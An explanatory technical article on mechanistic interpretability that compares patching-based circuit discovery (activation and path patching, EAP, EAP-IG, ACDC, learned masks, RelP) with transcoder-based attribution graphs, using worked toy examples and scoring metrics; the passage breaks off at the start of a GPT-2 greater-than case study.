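# Attribution graphs compared with patching-based circuit discovery

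## What a circuit is and how the two approaches look for one

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts, and of the connections between them, that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. Circuit discovery belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does through the computations inside it. Researchers in this field mostly study language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. They ask narrow questions, such as which parts of a model produced the name that completes a particular sentence, and what each part passed on to the next.

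In patching-based methods, the researcher looks for a circuit by swapping or switching off parts of the model itself and measuring how the output changes. In circuit tracing, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, the researcher first trains a second, sparser network to imitate some of the model's layers, then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of how that network's units feed into one another on a single prompt.

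The two approaches are hard to compare. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers look for circuits among whole layers and others among learned features or single neurons, and that they score circuits with different metrics. Few studies have run both approaches on the same model and task, so most of the evidence for choosing between them is indirect.

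### Transformers as graphs

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the list at each token position, which is called the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions by computing weights over the earlier tokens and copying information from them in proportion to those weights. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, using a large set of neurons, and often transforms information or retrieves a fact. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

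Heads and MLP layers add their output to the residual stream and erase nothing. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is simply the token's starting value plus everything that the layers have written so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The input to any late component is a sum with one term for each earlier component, and an experimenter can change one term without changing the others. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. A node is a unit of computation, such as a head, an MLP layer or a learned feature. An edge is the route from one node's output to another node's input. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges.

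The textbook example of a circuit consists of two attention heads and the edge between them. Given the sequence A B C A B, many models predict C. In a two-layer attention-only model, a head in the first layer writes the identity of the previous token to each position. A second head, the induction head, uses that information to find the position after the earlier B and copies the C from there.

### Patching the model's own parts

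Activation patching starts from a contrast pair, two near-identical prompts with different correct answers. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which OpenAI's GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the correct answer to "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

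The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its internal activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved clean value, and let the rest of the computation continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and +1.5 after the patch. Patching that head has restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. Repeating the test at every layer and position gives a map of these effects. In Nanda's map of the residual stream, the decisive information is at the second mention of the name until about layer 7, and it moves to the final token over layers 7 and 8.

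Patching can also go the other way, by saving activations from the corrupted run and pasting them into the clean run to see what breaks. The two directions are not equivalent. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), pasting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which are necessary to keep it.

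If a component needs the right signal from both A and B, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone does nothing. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers knock out one of the heads that copy the name in the John and Mary task, backup heads take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so removing one head may reveal only about 30% of what it contributes.

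The choice of prompt pair also limits what patching can find. Both of Nanda's prompts contain two names and call for a name as the next word. A component that detects "a name comes next" behaves the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and it is left out of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise narrow changes for exploring and a broad set of changes, such as replacing all the names, for confirming a whole circuit.

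Patching an activation can change the output through any later part of the model. Path patching limits the change to one route by giving the new value to a single receiving component while all the others keep the old one. Unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or writes to the output directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, for example, the experimenter patches a late MLP layer only along its direct route to the logits, so any change in the answer must come from that layer and not from later ones. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the procedure into a formal test for any claim that a behaviour runs along certain routes.

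Ablation means removing a part's contribution, and there are three common versions:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to its value on a corrupted prompt, which makes it the same operation as pasting corrupted into clean.

Researchers disagree about which ablation is best. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer corrupted prompts, partly because zeros and averages can push the model into states it never reaches on real text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) favours mean ablation, because early experiments with activation patching easily gave good scores but "qualitatively unsatisfying" circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. A likely reason is that a corrupted prompt preserves everything the two prompts share, so a small circuit can rely on that shared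 computation without including it. If so, the right ablation depends on whether one wants to explain the difference between two prompts or the whole behaviour.

Finding a full circuit means repeating these tests across thousands of edges, and several methods automate the work. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and removing those that barely affect the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the patching effect of every edge at once, and its refinement EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path between the two inputs. Learned-mask methods attach an on/off weight to each edge or node and train those weights so that a small remaining subset still reproduces the behaviour. Researchers have mostly run these methods on a task, meaning a dataset of similar prompts over which they average the scores,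 although Barez and colleagues describe a version of EAP-IG for single prompts. These methods produce a list of heads and MLP layers with the connections between them, but researchers still have to work out what each head does.

### Tracing features through a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) learn new units from the model's activity, because a whole head or MLP layer plays many unrelated roles across different texts and even a single neuron often responds to several unconnected concepts.

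The tool for this is a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input as the layer, computes activations for a very large number of features, and rebuilds the layer's output from the few that are not zero. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt output and the use of many features at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present an open-source library for the method in *circuit-tracer*, note that transcoders often have at least 32 times as many features as the input has dimensions. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) contributes only to its own layer's MLP output. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of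 Anthropic's commercial models.

Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, the replacement model produced the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular completion, researchers build a more exact copy for that prompt, called a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add the transcoder's error back to each MLP output. The local replacement model then matches the original's output on that prompt exactly. Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors also makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error corrections.

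In an attribution graph, the nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections and the candidate output tokens, and each edge is the linear contribution of one node to another. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five hundredfold, but hundreds of nodes often remain. To interpret the graph, the researcher looks up the texts on which each feature fires, labels the features, and groups those with similar roles into "supernodes".

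In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains a path for each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, running from features for the word, through features that promote its first letter, to features that promote "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and test it in the original model by steering, which means setting features to a chosen multiple of their value (here −1) and observing the effect. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA", as expected from the graph. These tests are coarse because they usually perturb whole groups of features, and the team kept whichever of several layer ranges had the largest effect.

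The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node stands for the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It feeds later nodes but has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so tracing back through the graph stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from. In a later review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

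Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information heads moved but not why they moved it from that position. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the induction behaviour described above. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" straight to the prediction "Sally". It omits the key step, that the head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it. Patching methods use the heads themselves as nodes and can recover that step.

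### Scoring a circuit

Two scores are standard for judging a circuit. Let $m$ be the behaviour metric, such as the logit difference averaged over a dataset. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. Then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

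*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the faithfulness formula with mean ablation, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents faithfulness and completeness together. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Completeness should be 0 because removing a circuit that contains everything relevant should leave none of the behavior.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5. With only the circuit running, the difference is 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only the circuit removed, it is 1.9, so completeness is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The circuit alone recovers 80% of the behaviour, but the model keeps 40% without it, which suggests that the circuit leaves out redundant routes. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts outside the circuit reduce the logit difference on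 balance.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 20-neuron circuits for 16 prompts in the style of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Average faithfulness was 1.01, and 14 of the 16 circuits reached at least 0.95. Only 11 had a completeness of 0.2 or lower. In that paper, a completeness of 0.2 means that the target word keeps a fifth of its probability when the circuit is removed.

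Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the published circuit for the John and Mary task and found systematically lower faithfulness with resample ablation than with mean ablation. The score also changed when the test ablated edges instead of nodes, and it rose when the mean was computed over more prompts. Two papers that both report a faithfulness of 0.8 may therefore describe circuits of quite different quality.

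"Completeness" has other meanings too. In an older test, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts, researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. Ameisen and colleagues define a "completeness score" for attribution graphs, where a higher score is better because more of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of error nodes.

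None of these scores shows whether the model uses the described mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. It matters most for their own method, because the local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so matching outputs are not evidence that the intermediate steps match. To check, they made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

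Patching-based circuits avoid the stand-in because their nodes are the model's own parts, but a researcher can still misinterpret what those parts do. Causal scrubbing tests the interpretation more strictly. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the interpretation is right, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* do not fully pass this test.

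The approaches also differ in what the researcher has to supply. Hanna and colleagues stress that an attribution graph needs only a single prompt, whereas earlier work needed a dataset and a metric. Pairs of prompts are still useful with attribution graphs, because a graph contains only active features. To find features the model had suppressed, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

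| Method family | Unit | Prompts | Contrast pair | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching and ACDC | Heads, MLP layers and the edges between them; finer units are possible | One pair for a single patch, usually a dataset for a circuit | Yes, unless zero or mean ablation replaces it | None |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Edges between components | Usually a dataset; a single-prompt version of EAP-IG exists | Yes, in the standard form | None |
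| Learned masks | Edges, or nodes from whole blocks down to neurons | A dataset | Only if masked parts take corrupted-prompt values | Mask weights, for each task |
| Attribution graphs | Features, with tokens, error nodes and output tokens | One | No | Transcoders, once per model |

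## What each method's score measures

The scores from patching methods and attribution graphs measure different quantities, so the two can disagree about a model even when both work as designed. A function small enough to work out by hand shows where the differences come from.

Suppose that two components of a model, A and B, write the numbers $a$ and $b$, and that a later unit C combines them:

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

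Both signals and the output are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Either signal alone is enough for the full output, so the two are redundant, much like the name-copying heads and their backups in the John and Mary task. Researchers call this arrangement an OR gate.

The function also equals $a + b - n$, where $n = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The term $n$ acts like a neuron that switches on when $a + b$ exceeds 1 and subtracts the excess. On the clean prompt, $n$ is 1 and the output is 1 + 1 − 1. A patching method that uses whole layers as nodes may treat C as one unit, whereas an attribution graph gives $n$ its own node.

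### Exact patching and its gradient estimates

The most direct score for an edge $e$ is the change in the metric $m$ when the experimenter overwrites that edge's clean activation with the corrupted one. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write it as

$$\left|\, m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \,\right|$$

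where "do" marks the overwriting. In the example, corrupting $a$ alone gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the effect is 0, and the same holds for $b$. Going the other way, restoring $a$ alone in the corrupted run gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, which recovers the whole output. Both results are correct. Neither signal is necessary and each is sufficient. But a researcher who runs only the first test will conclude that A and B are irrelevant, and the individual effects add up to 0 or to 2, never to the difference of 1 that separates the two prompts.

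Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 of them. EAP avoids this with a first-order approximation. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly:

$$m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(e = e_{\text{corr}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

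Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all edges using two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

At the clean point of the example, $a + b$ is 2 and the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and EAP assigns 0 to both signals. At the corrupted point the gradient is 1, and the same formula gives 1 for each. Both estimates happen to match exact patching in the corresponding direction. The approximation fails if we remove the redundancy and let a single signal $a$ produce min(1, 2$a$). Corrupting $a$ then changes the output from 1 to 0, but EAP still gives 0 because the function is flat at $a = 1$.

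This flat-gradient problem led Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, to propose EAP-IG. They borrowed integrated gradients, a technique for scoring input words that averages the gradient along a straight path between two inputs. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{K}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

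Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. Each step runs the model on a blend of the two prompts. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both rise from 0 to 1 in proportion to the blend. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. Each signal therefore scores 0.5 (ignoring the sign), and the two scores add up to the full difference of 1. Hanna and colleagues use five steps in practice. In this example the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score would be 0.4.

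*Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced a variant that moves one activation at a time and leaves the rest of the clean run unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses this variant as its baseline. In the example, $a$ goes from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1. The function is flat along that path, so the score is 0. Adding up the slope along the path gives exactly the effect of corrupting $a$ alone, so with enough steps this variant estimates exact patching better than EAP-IG does. For the same reason, it misses redundant signals that EAP-IG picks up.

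The choice of metric can also make the gradient uninformative. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a common metric for exact patching because it suits any task. It reaches its minimum of 0 when the model runs unchanged, so every gradient at the clean point is also 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it takes gradients at blended inputs, which lie away from that minimum.

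### How closely the estimates track exact patching

The gradient estimate is rough on real models. Syed and colleagues compared its score for each edge with the exact patching score on the Docstring task, in which a small transformer predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The two sets of scores were weakly correlated (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. When they moved one badly overestimated edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the clean end overstated the total change. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way.

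EAP nonetheless recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks in the same paper. A method only has to rank the important edges near the top, and it can do that even if its scores are off by a factor of two on most edges. On the John and Mary task, edges in the published circuit tended to score further from zero, and only six edges outside it scored beyond ±0.25. This is limited support for the ranking, because people assembled the published circuits by hand and probably left out some edges and included superfluous ones. On the Docstring task, running EAP and then running ACDC on the edges it kept recovered the circuit better than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend that order.

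Better estimates would not remove every error, because all of these methods score each edge separately and then combine the edges into a circuit. In tests on GPT-2 Small by Hanna and colleagues, circuits built from exact patching scores sometimes beat those from both EAP and EAP-IG, but the team warns that even exact scores, taken one edge at a time, may lead to a worse circuit than ACDC's step-by-step search. In the OR gate, for example, both edges into C have an exact effect of 0, so a researcher who drops every low-scoring edge drops both, and the output falls to 0.

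*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises a related objection, that edges ranked independently can form disconnected sets that carry no signal from input to output. In models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of matched size recovered 79–99%. That comparison selected edges by simply taking the top $k$. Hanna and colleagues had already replaced that rule with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits, so part of the gap may come from how the edges were selected and not from their scores.

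### Choosing edges together: ACDC and learned masks

ACDC re-evaluates the circuit after every removal. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$ and work backwards from the output. For each edge, they call the circuit with that edge corrupted $H_{\text{new}}$, and they remove the edge for good if

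$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and of the circuit, averaged over the dataset, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit and allows it to stray further from the model. The test compares $H_{\text{new}}$ with the current circuit, so each removal may add almost $\tau$ to the divergence, and many small losses can add up.

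Suppose ACDC runs on the example, with the change in output standing in for the KL divergence, and tests the edge from B first. Without that edge, the output stays at min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so ACDC removes it. Removing the edge from A as well would reduce the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC had tested A first, the circuit would contain B instead. Conmy and colleagues report one real case where edge order changed the result. The circuit in the example is faithful, since A alone reproduces the output, but it contains only half of what the model uses. A researcher who tried to switch off the behaviour by ablating A would see no change.

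Learned-mask methods train all the edges' on/off weights together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, attach a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 to the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ and blend the clean activation $y_j$ with the corrupted activation $\tilde{y}_j$:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

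The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{circuit}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Here $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is a target that rises from 0 during training. The first term preserves the behaviour, and the other two penalise circuits that are too large. Training had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone, so a second set of masks on whole nodes lets it discard many edges at once. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into 0 or 1. Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison with ACDC, learns node masks with a similar trade-off. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) also trains edge masks with a behaviour loss and a penalty on the number of edges.

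For the OR gate, the output under the masks is min(1, $z_a + z_b$). Once training has settled on masks of 0 or 1, keeping both edges gives the same output as keeping one but doubles the size penalty, while keeping neither loses the behaviour. A sufficiently sparse mask therefore keeps one edge, and which one depends on chance, such as the random noise added during training. Joint training does prevent the method from dropping both edges. Bhaskar and colleagues claim this as an advantage over EAP, which scores each edge without accounting for whether other edges are present.

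*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* looked for these patterns in real circuits by grouping edges according to the type of gate they feed. Even in circuits built by combining the two directions of patching, EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges than ADDER edges, where each input adds its own share to the output. The paper attributes this to OR edges contributing least to the output. Edge Pruning also found few AND edges, where both inputs are needed, because each edge in a pair carries only half of the gate's effect and training tends to suppress it. ACDC kept the three types in nearly equal numbers, which the paper attributes to ACDC not ranking edges by effect. This balance does not show that ACDC finds every OR edge, and the single-direction version worked through above cannot find them all.

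All of these methods also depend on a single measure of behaviour and can lose components that work against it. The John and Mary circuit contains "negative" heads that lower the correct name's logit. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC runs missed these heads when the metric was the logit difference. With KL divergence, the runs recovered them only at very small thresholds. Methods that rank edges by absolute score, such as EAP, can keep components like these. Hanna and colleagues note that ranking by signed score would produce better-performing circuits but would discard these components.

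### Edges in an attribution graph

An attribution graph needs no corrupted prompt and removes nothing. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge as the source's activation times a linear weight. Leaving out token positions, it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

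The vector $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$, adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. The vector $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads at layer $\ell_t$. The term $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a change at layer $\ell$ affects layer $\ell_t$ when the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors are held at their recorded values. Holding them fixed makes this effect linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

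If $n$ is treated as a feature, the graph for the OR gate's clean prompt has edges of +1 from $a$ to the output, +1 from $a$ to $n$, and −1 from $n$ to the output. So $a$ contributes +1 directly and −1 through $n$, and the same is true of $b$. Each signal's net contribution is therefore 0, which is also the effect of corrupting that signal alone. In this sum, the output of 1 comes from the constant −1 inside $n$, which reaches the output with its sign reversed. But the graph still shows the actual mechanism, which consists of both signals and the neuron that cancels the excess.

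Pruning does not remove them either. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value, scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output. With $A$ as the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, the output has three incoming edges of equal size, so each counts for 1/3, and the two edges into $n$ count for 1/2 each. The influence of $a$ is 1/3 directly plus 1/3 × 1/2 through $n$, for a total of 1/2, and the influence of $b$ is the same. EAP-IG gives the same numbers, but they have a different meaning. An influence of 1/2 means that half of the normalized path weight reaching the output starts at $a$, with positive and negative paths counted alike. It does not predict the effect of removing $a$.

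In this example, the graph and exact patching disagree mostly because they use different nodes. If a researcher gives $n$ its own node in a patching experiment and corrupts only the edge from A to the output, the output is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Corrupting only the edge from A to $n$ switches $n$ off and raises the output to 2. The effects are −1 and +1, which are the graph's +1 and −1 with the signs reversed. ACDC, applied to this finer graph with a threshold below 1, would keep all five edges, since removing any one of them moves the output to 0 or 2. Patching A as a whole measures its *total effect* along all routes, and here the effects along those routes cancel. An attribution-graph edge measures a *direct effect*, the part that does not pass through any other feature. Both measures are valid, but a component with large direct effects may have no total effect.

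Real graphs contain long chains of features, so a total effect has to be estimated from the product of many edges. Ameisen and colleagues tested this estimate by ablating one feature and measuring the change in a later one. The rankings by influence and by measured effect had a correlation of 0.72. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone did. These results make influence a reasonably good guide to what to test next. The 0.72 isn't comparable to the 0.27 from Syed and colleagues, because the first is for transcoder features and the second is for edges between components.

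The graph also differs from patching because it describes a single prompt instead of comparing two. A component D that adds 1 to the output on both prompts, like the detector for "a name comes next" in the John and Mary task, gets 0 from patching and its gradient estimates but an edge of +1 in the attribution graph. A component E that is inactive on the clean prompt and subtracts 1 on the corrupted one gets −1 from patching but has no edge in the clean prompt's graph, because its activation there is 0. Ameisen and colleagues found this second case in the Michael Jordan prompts, where features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features and so let the model answer.

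A patching score and a graph edge may therefore rank the same two components in opposite orders without either being wrong. A component ranks high in the graph if it contributes a lot on this prompt, and high in patching if its contribution changes when the prompt does. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a standard for their purposes, because parallel mechanisms often cooperate and any one of them may be dispensable. That is sensible for describing the computation, but finding out what to remove to stop a behaviour still requires ablation.

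The last difference, and probably the most serious, is how the methods treat attention. Suppose an attention head copies the value 1 from an earlier token with weight 0.9, and this weight depends on a signal from component Q. If corrupting Q lowers the weight to 0.1, the output drops by 0.8. Exact patching measures this drop, and the EAP gradient at least includes the route through the attention weight. The attribution graph holds the weight fixed at 0.9, so it has an edge of 0.9 from the copied value and none from Q through the attention pattern.

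In a realistic example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended with "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph traces the answer back to the "B" among the options but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Interventions pointed to three features that fire on correct answers and play a crucial role, apparently by directing attention. The team's steering experiments also hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot detect effects of this kind that a graph has missed.

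### RelP: the same linearisation on the model's own units

The frozen model behind an attribution graph does not require transcoders. RelP applies the same idea to heads, layers or neurons. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, start from the EAP-style estimate for a component and replace the gradient with a different coefficient, $\rho$:

$$\text{RelP}(c) = (c_{\text{patch}} - c_{\text{original}})^{\top}\, \rho$$

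The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks. It starts with a score at the output and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. For a transformer this comes down to a few changes to the backward pass:

- Attention weights and normalisation factors count as constants, as in an attribution graph.
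- An activation function such as SiLU, which computes $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, becomes multiplication by a constant, the value of $\sigma(x)$ on this prompt.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, the coefficient is half the gradient.

SiLU has its lowest point at $x \approx -1.28$, so its gradient there is 0, although the neuron's output is about −0.28. An ordinary gradient estimate therefore gives the neuron's input no importance. RelP freezes the factor $\sigma(x)$ at about 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 ≈ −0.28, which matches the neuron's output. In effect, RelP replaces the slope at a point with the slope of the straight line from zero to that point. The halving rule applies to products such as $x \cdot x$. At $x = 3$ the output is 9, but the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18, because the gradient counts each factor once. The halving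 rule reduces this to 9.

The link to circuit tracing is explicit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which developed the method at the same time. The paper describes RelP as a gradient taken through a replacement model that leaves the forward pass unchanged. When there is no corrupted prompt, it uses zero as the baseline, and the edge from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ becomes

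$$\text{RelP}_{s \to t} = v_s\, \frac{\partial v_t^{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v_s^{\text{replacement}}}$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the neurons' activations. This has the same form as the attribution-graph edge, an activation times a linear weight. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between makes it a direct effect, and leaving them open makes it a total effect. Since the units belong to the model, there are no transcoder errors and no error nodes. The price is that the neurons have to be interpretable enough to use, a question that the paper examines in a case study of questions about state capitals.

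In the OR gate, freezing the activation function changes nothing, because a ReLU that is on already passes its input through unchanged. Each signal has a total RelP score of 0, as with EAP at the clean point, and direct edges of +1 to the output and +1 to $n$, as in the attribution graph. RelP can therefore match either method, depending on where one blocks the gradient.

| Method | Result for $a$ and $b$ | What the result measures |
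|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one signal corrupted in the clean run | 0 each | Whether the signal is necessary |
| Exact patching, one signal restored in the corrupted run | 1 each | Whether the signal is sufficient |
| EAP, gradient at the clean point | 0 each | Estimate of the necessity test |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 each (0.4 with five steps) | Average sensitivity between the two prompts |
| ACDC, C as one node | Keeps whichever signal it tests last | A small set that is sufficient |
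| Sparse learned mask, C as one node | Keeps one, by chance | A small set that is sufficient |
| Attribution graph | +1 directly, −1 through $n$, for each | Direct contributions on the clean prompt |
| RelP, total effect | 0 each | Effect in the frozen model |

RelP tracks exact patching far better than the plain gradient does in the parts of real models where the gradient is least accurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs for the John and Mary task, in eight models from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were also large in the residual stream, where activations are large and normalisation disrupts a linear estimate. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as the gradient estimate. The comparison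 covered only nodes on a single task, so it does not show how well RelP would rank the edges of a Docstring circuit.

The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the rules more carefully. It may be smaller partly because RelP freezes the attention weights, while exact patching lets later heads change where they attend. RelP therefore gives a score of 0 to any component that acts only by changing where a later head attends, like Q above, however much the model depends on it.

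## The greater-than task in GPT-2, studied by path patching and by transcoder graphs

Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 11. Researchers looked for the mechanism with path patching in 2023, per-layer transcoders in 2024, and a CLT and an attribution graph in 2025. This is one of the clearest cases of a single behaviour in a single model being studied with both patching and transcoders, but the comparison isn't controlled. Different teams used slightly different prompts and different rules for choosing which units to examine, and those rules account for some of the differences in their findings.

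### The task and its score

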